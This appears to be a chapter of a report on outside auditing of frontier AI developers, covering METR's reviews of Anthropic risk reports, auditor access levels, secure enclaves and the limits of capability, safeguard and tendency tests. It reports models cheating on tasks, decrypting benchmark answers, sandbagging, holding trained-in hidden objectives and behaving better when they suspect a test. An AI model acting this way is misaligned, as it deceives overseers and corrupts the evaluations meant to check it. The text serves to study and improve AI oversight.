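The argument now rested on four claims. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted three: that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, that its tests had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6's limits made ambitious harm very difficult under existing security and monitoring. METR was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

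One reason was that the model could probably recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of bad behavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. When METR tested how long a task the model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its equipment and how it detected cheating. None of the behavior was catastrophic, but tests that missed it may also miss more serious behavior.

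In one private exchange, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One significant objection was that Anthropic had not stated clearly, preferably in a form that tests could refute, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. The other was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, when earlier stages of training could also cause it. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and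 METR wants to remove that power from later agreements.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record of public use is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model, and it never exists for a model the company keeps internal.

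### A survey of sixteen employees

The next review was the most critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also argued that AI research would probably be among the first fields to be automated, so other dangerous fields were safe for now too.

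By then, models had scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, defined as being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools.

METR obtained the questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff, and some internal data on the pace of research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems:

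- The lowest answer available was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 45 percent had to tick the same box.
- Five people had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given reassuring answers.
- The survey's opening lines told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, which may have nudged them toward "no."
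- METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

METR also found a gap in the logic, since AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore does not rule out the danger.

Anthropic's count was also wrong. One of the five survey respondents never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic recorded a "no" (METR, 2026). METR repeated the error in its March review of the sabotage report, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It discovered the mistake only when it asked for more detail about the survey. Even a skilled reviewer will repeat a company's mistake if it sees only the company's summary.

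METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and wrote a second version of the review on that basis, but it recommends reading the first.

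METR accepted the conclusion in all three reviews, but by May it was relying mostly on evidence from outside the report. A reader who looks only at the verdict, which is the part a company is most likely to quote, would miss this. METR was judging someone else's argument each time, though it has since made its own assessment of four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

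### Checking whether a company followed its own framework

None of these reviews established whether Anthropic had kept to its policy in general. That would take what *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls a compliance review, in which an outside party compares what the company did with what its framework requires. If the framework requires tests every six months, the reviewer looks for dated results. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges the quality of the tests and whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk.

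A compliance review can be slight or searching. Homewood and colleagues outline three versions:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject specialists |
| What do they examine? | Documents on how the company is organized | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also daily operations, models and computer systems |
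| How do they judge? | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of specific checks | By a full list of specific checks |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What must wait if the company fails? | Nothing | Certain actions, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in key areas |
| How often? | No fixed schedule | Every year | Every year |

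The public would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version, since a company could fail the review and still truthfully announce that it had undergone one. The fuller versions cost more and expose more secrets, but they could also change behavior. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers.

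Anthropic has promised a third-party compliance review about once a year. Its policy limits this to the main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes."

Such a review could settle whether Anthropic's February 2026 risk report should have covered Claude Mythos Preview, a question raised by an online commenter, joanv. Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on February 24, 2026, the day it published the report and its rewritten policy. A reviewer could compare the policy's wording with the company's records of that day and of what it then knew about the model. Under the July version of the policy, a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so Anthropic could leave out a model that arrived that late. It would still have to produce a separate analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model posed significantly greater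 risks than those it had already analyzed.

### Do compliance reviews reward weak frameworks?

A company that promises little can easily comply. Cohere's framework, as METR classified it in December 2025, has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a release, so a compliance review could never find that Cohere had released a model past its own threshold. Anthropic's framework does have thresholds, so Anthropic could fail such a review. If customers and journalists see only "compliant" or "not compliant," the company with the stricter policy takes the greater risk.

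A company can also respond to a failure by loosening the rule it broke, and then pass the next review. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One set of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months. Other tests had not been designed to establish the numerical safety margin in the policy, and the new policy dropped the number. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, because rushing made the tests worse and nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. To its credit, it also disclosed the shortfalls itself.

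Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honor a threshold even where they think it shouldn't count, because people rushing toward a release will find reasons to make exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is more forgiving of the 2026 rewrite. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both concerns are legitimate. If companies can never relax a rule, they will write only rules they are sure to meet.

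The usual reply to the weak-framework objection is that reviewers should also judge companies against an outside standard. Financial auditors already do this, since they apply accounting rules that the company didn't write. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, which METR quotes in its survey, companies should define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. A framework without these levels would not meet that standard, even if the company followed the framework faithfully.

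An outside standard of this kind can establish that a threshold exists, but setting it correctly takes expert judgment. METR's disagreements with Anthropic suggest how much two parties can dispute even when they share data and agree on the conclusion. A standard that everyone can accept may also be low, which would give a company with a stricter policy a reason to relax it.

The objection therefore holds against publishing a compliance verdict alone, but not against checking compliance, because a review of a policy's adequacy is worthless if nobody follows the policy. A reviewer could publish two verdicts together, one on whether the company followed its framework and one on whether the framework meets the outside standard. The reviewer could also list every change since the last review that lowered a requirement, so that readers would know if a company had passed by relaxing its rules.

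## How much an auditor needs to see

Someone who spent a week typing questions into a model and someone who spent months reading its developer's internal records might both publish an "independent audit." Readers need to know what the company let the auditor see before they can judge how much to trust either audit.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read the outputs, but can't look inside it. This is enough to prove that a model can do something, such as write a program that exploits a software flaw, because the auditor can ask for one and check that it works. But the auditor can't prove that no request would produce such a program, because nobody can try every request.

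Black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. The black-box access described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's written reasoning, a version never trained to refuse, and the option to switch off the filters. Without these, an auditor who gets no dangerous answers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked them.

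Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in a million tries. An auditor who only collects answers will probably never see it, but one who has the probabilities can calculate how likely it is by multiplying together the probabilities of its words. Gray-box access still can't establish whether a different question would produce that answer more often.

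White-box access lets an auditor see everything, including the weights, and retrain the model. To test whether someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals in a day, the auditor can spend a day trying to remove them. The auditor still can't determine whether the model has the goals its developer intended, because nobody yet knows how to read goals reliably from weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls access to documents and people "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can use a dated release form and a conversation with the person who signed it to determine whether the company finished its tests before the release, but not what the model can do.

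Researchers define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count any retraining as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the auditor's own data as gray-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do with the model, not just give the label.

### The case against black-box audits

As of January 2024, the known voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and little documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs to test, and often misses jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior). The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them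 without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures with less guesswork. They can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to adjust a prompt step by step toward one that makes the model misbehave. They can also retrain the model to bring out abilities it has but does not normally show.

The blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by mathbabe, who does black-box audits for a living, called the paper a "weird result" of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took the middle position that an informative audit requires at least black-box access and that stronger access needs a reason. Black-box tests expose few secrets, work on any kind of system, and measure what the system does, though that last advantage is smaller for a model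 that can recognize a test.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power to compare the value of each. The value of access depended on the task. When the networks estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, more queries and larger networks helped, but seeing the classifier's internals rarely did. When they had to catch a developer secretly substituting the answer to a different question, networks that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

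Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four open language models. They scored each detector network by the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to more layers barely raised the average.

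A company that refuses full access could therefore offer a little gray-box access and lose few of the benefits, at least for this task. With the most data and full access, the networks averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. This is a serious limit, because an auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance what kind to expect.

### The hidden-objective experiment

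In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, by exploiting its flaws. The researchers invented the flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing them, then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. The model also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general objective.

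Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing about its objective. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

The experiment is good evidence that deep access helps, but only one team went without it, and that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell how much each one helped. A company that hands over its weights but keeps its training data secret shouldn't assume that its auditors would do as well.

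In later experiments, the most effective auditing tool needed only black-box access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped somewhat with the easier models and little with the harder ones. One of them, which pushes the model's internal state toward honesty, cut the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

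These results don't refute the 2025 experiment. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use evidence its tools had found, so human specialists might get more out of white-box access. The agent also never had the training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern in models with planted medical biases. Three white-box tools all helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

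*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were innocent but behaved oddly. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on them, with access to transcripts and some of the models' internals, and classified only one correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. After another 80 person-hours, now with permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

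Retraining on a single correctly answered test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so it didn't reliably show which ones were. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it is sandbagging, only to bring out any hidden ability and measure it. This requires permission to retrain the model, which companies seldom give.

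### Four assurance levels

In the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, the higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with written reasoning and filters that can be switched off; some internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; safety cases, test logs and incident records; interviews in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; any record, process or relevant employee | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
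| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the released one | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the audit's own monitoring |
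| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skilled elicitation to find; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
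| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

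The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying and that the areas sampled are typical of the rest, so the audit can catch carelessness but probably not deception. To catch deception, the auditor needs to know about every large model the company trains, which requires compute accounting that nobody can yet do well.

### How to word an audit opinion

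Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. In the AAL-1 sample, the auditors report that three weeks of testing through an API produced "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." This is a narrower claim than saying that the system can't do so, and it includes the length and method of the testing.

In the AAL-2 sample, the auditors report that they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirm that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment," which leaves open whether it did so for others. In the AAL-3 sample, the auditors report "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments" and rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. Only the auditors in the AAL-4 sample confirm that the company complied "even accounting for potential evasion attempts."

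These samples are a sentence each, and a real opinion needs more. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should list their assumptions and expire when those stop holding, since a company can loosen a filter the day after the auditors leave. A fuller AAL-1 opinion might read as follows, with invented details:

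> From March 2 to March 20, we tested version 3.1 of the model through an API. None of our 300 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeded with the filters on, but 212 did with them off, so this result depends on the filters. We relied on the company's statement that version 3.1 is the version it sells. We did not examine its other models or the security of the weights. This opinion lapses if the company changes the filters or gives the model new tools.

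A company's press office could still shorten the opinion to "independent auditors found no way to misuse our model," but anyone who read the full opinion would know the summary was wrong.

An auditor also needs a way to report that the company withheld information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite financial auditing standards as precedent, which require an auditor who can't get enough evidence about something important to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

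### Where practice stands on the scale

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues, who count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Evaluators often had little time as well. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators didn't test.

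METR saw enough unpublished material in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports for the reviews to count as AAL-1 or slightly above. Each review examined one written argument, whereas an AAL-2 audit covers the company's practices more broadly.

The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face had tighter limits. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The inquiry was meant to investigate one incident, not audit the company, but as an audit it would not have reached AAL-1.

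Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for longer periods, could bring practice closer to AAL-2. The January estimate that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 depended on companies and auditors first working out how to protect trade secrets, which they were still arguing about in October.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

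Having a company employee watch the evaluators would weaken the audit, because the employee would learn what they are testing for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe, so that it can't prepare for the test. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would also weaken the audit, because it would make it harder for them to compare developers, and there are already few qualified people.

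Other industries have less intrusive methods. Auditors can read sensitive documents in a room at the company, on a monitored computer that blocks copying. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each auditor needs, a log of every file opened, and nondisclosure agreements.

Companies considering a merger often use a clean team, a few people who have no part in setting prices and who study confidential figures and pass on only their conclusions. A firm that wants to buy a competitor needs to know the competitor's prices, but its sales staff must not see them because the deal may fall through. In an AI audit, two members of the team could inspect a secret training method and tell their colleagues whether it matches the company's description.

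Some problems, such as a new product that bypasses the filters, are visible only to a person who has all the facts, so a divided team can miss them.

Auditors can also work with a model's internals without getting a copy of them. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor sends analysis software to the company, which runs it on the model and returns the results. This allows nearly every white-box test, but the auditor has to trust that the company ran the software unaltered and on the right model.

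### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can remove some of the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer, built so that not even the computer's owner can read or secretly alter what happens inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to run an evaluation in one:

1. One party starts an enclave on a rented cloud computer. Its chip contains a secret key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for signatures made with that key.
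2. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with the key. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint, so both parties can check that the enclave is running what they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test questions, both encrypted. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results. The parties then shut it down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

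The auditor tests the model without receiving its weights or showing the company the questions. Keeping the questions secret matters because test data can leak into training. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

The initial trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours. The test used only five biology questions. Both the questions and the model, GPT-2, were already public, so there was nothing to protect.

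In the trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, both sides had real secrets. AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues believe nobody had done this before with a proprietary model of this class and another organization's private test.

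The auditors in the trial still had to take a good deal on trust. Google needed some proprietary software to run the model, and AVERI accepted that the auditors could not inspect it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so the auditors had to trust the party with the most reason to interfere.

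Scale is another problem. The trial ran a small model on a single processor, but the largest models need many linked processors. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5 percent, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

A test in an enclave also doesn't prove that customers get the model the auditors tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave publish a signed record tying the test result to the model's fingerprint. Customers could later get evidence that an answer came from that same model. So far this works only for smaller or compressed models, and a compressed model may not behave exactly like the original.

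### Leaks and selective disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers could also pass on know-how by accident. Charnock and colleagues still consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can probably contain the risk. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, but an AI evaluator is more likely than an accountant to understand a training method and to work for a rival later.

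Auditors worry that a company will choose what they see, which it could do without lying. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but never see a riskier system. What an evaluator needs to judge risk can also overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property, one person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. For example, a training method could be a valuable trade secret and also the reason a model has learned to hide its reasoning.

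Nondisclosure agreements, clean teams and enclaves do nothing about selective disclosure, because they protect only information the company has already agreed to provide. To address it, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pick logs at random instead of accepting the company's selection, compare internal documents with published ones, and give employees a protected way to report what is missing. Compute accounting could also reveal models the company never mentioned.

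Selective disclosure is harder to fix than leaks. A company can prohibit leaks by contract and trace them with access logs, but an auditor may never find out about a document that nobody mentioned. It therefore makes sense to let the company set strict rules for how auditors handle its secrets, but to give it little say over which secrets they examine. Some material, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen, is so dangerous that only one or two cleared specialists should read it. If the company withholds anything else, the audit opinion should state the kind of material withheld and which conclusions the auditors could not reach without it.

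## What tests of a model can and cannot establish

An auditor with access to a model can run three kinds of test on it, or repeat the developer's tests. Each kind supports a different claim.

| Test of | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Hard tasks, given to a version of the model that does not refuse | A score to compare with a threshold, or with people who work without the model | The model can do the dangerous thing, or probably can't |
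| Safeguards | Attempts to get forbidden help from the finished product | How many attempts succeed, how serious the successes are, and how many harmless requests the filters block | Attackers with this much skill and time rarely succeed |
| Tendencies | Situations in which the finished model could misbehave | How often it does | The model rarely misbehaves in situations like these |

A refusal can hide an ability, so testers measure refusals and abilities on different versions of the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, gives results of both kinds for propaganda campaigns. A version without refusals fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign by itself, and the finished model refused to try. If a later model had that ability, only its refusals and other safeguards would prevent it from running a campaign.

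A careful tester also names the claims its tests do not address. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It said it had not assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties, and had not verified that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

### Dangerous capabilities

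Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and hacking, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 covers two biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and judged "with some uncertainty" that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

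Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2, from an exercise in which teams used the model to help write reports on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

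Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but asks what number would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because an auditor could repeat the whole evaluation, get the same numbers, and still have no rule for deciding whether the model passed.

Capability tests can also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment rested partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

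### Safeguards

In a safeguard test, people or programs attack the product in the form customers receive. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests, and more often than those on Opus 5. An auditor needs both results because a filter that blocked every request would also stop every attack.

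*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. When the safeguards trigger, they pass the request to a weaker fallback model. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests succeeded against the fallback, so an auditor who tested only the main model would have missed all of them.

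### Tendencies

To find out how a model tends to behave, testers put it in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. Much of this work is now automated. One AI system plays out invented situations with the model, and another scores the transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored about 30 kinds of behavior over 2,300 sessions, according to an *Overview* of the system card.

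The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models admit to being AI when a user asks. Among 17 text models, the rate of explicit disclosure ranged from 8 to 92 percent. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 percent. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by wording their questions differently.

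### What a clean result is worth

The 3/*n* rule behind the 300 attempts on the filters gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after any *n* independent trials without a failure. The bound is the rate *p* at which a run this clean would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The table applies this to a system that people use ten million times a day.

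| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. But a system with a real problem is also likely to pass every trial. If it fails once in a thousand uses, which is 10,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses, it has about a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so after one failure in 300 trials the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 percent.

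The last column of the table assumes that the auditor drew the trials at random from ordinary use. If all 300 trials were requests for help with a weapon, the 1 percent limit applies only to such requests. If 100 of the ten million daily users ask for that help, the limit allows about one success a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on what help the person received.

The bound doesn't hold if the tests don't resemble real use. If one request in a thousand is in a language the auditor never tried, and the safeguards fail on half of these, a system that handles 10 million requests a day will fail on 5,000 of them. The auditor could run 3 million trials in English without a failure and report a failure rate of at most one in a million, when the true rate is 500 times higher. The reported limit would be correct only for requests like those tested. The UK AISI result on wording suggests that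 differences much smaller than a change of language can matter. Attackers make this worse because they search for requests that the tests left out.

### The elicitation gap

A capability test measures what the testers got the model to do. The difference between that and the most the model can do is called the elicitation gap. Bad instructions, missing tools or too little time can widen it.

In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests AI models, examined why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex looked weaker than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, where it had scored 6.5 percentage points lower. Transluce ran the test again and read the transcripts with Docent, its software for searching them. The newer model had run out of time on 49 percent of its attempts, compared with 29 percent for the older one. The instructions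 never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

A mistake like this is harmless on a leaderboard, but in a test of weapons knowledge or hacking it could lead an auditor to report that a dangerous model was safe. The teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so their reports may understate what the model could contribute to users who didn't have those problems.

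Nobody can directly measure the gap between a model's test results and its best work, so auditors report how hard they tried to draw out that work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it had API access for 10 business days, could see the model's reasoning, and ran only a few tests itself. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Readers can tell from this that METR did not spend months trying to get the model to do its best.

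A fuller account would also give the number of attempts per task, the tools and computing budget for each attempt, and whether the testers could retrain the model. A graph of the score against effort would be the most informative addition. If the score leveled off well before the testers stopped, their result is probably near the model's limit. If it was still rising when they stopped, their result is only a minimum, and someone with a larger budget would probably get a higher score.

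### Models that recognize a test

Testers also have to worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study by the MATS training program and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at this. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had pointed out that it was being tested during a test of political flattery, which the evaluators described as "somewhat clumsy", and had asked them to be honest about what was happening.

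A model can score higher on a test by recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for obscure facts. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A reader who saw only the score would have overestimated the model's skill at searching.

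For tests of tendencies, the greater worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. The design is still useful because it measures how much a model's belief that it is being tested changes its behavior.

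Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a real choice. It found strong signs in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports finding almost nothing in the system card about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader doesn't know how far to discount the audit's good results.

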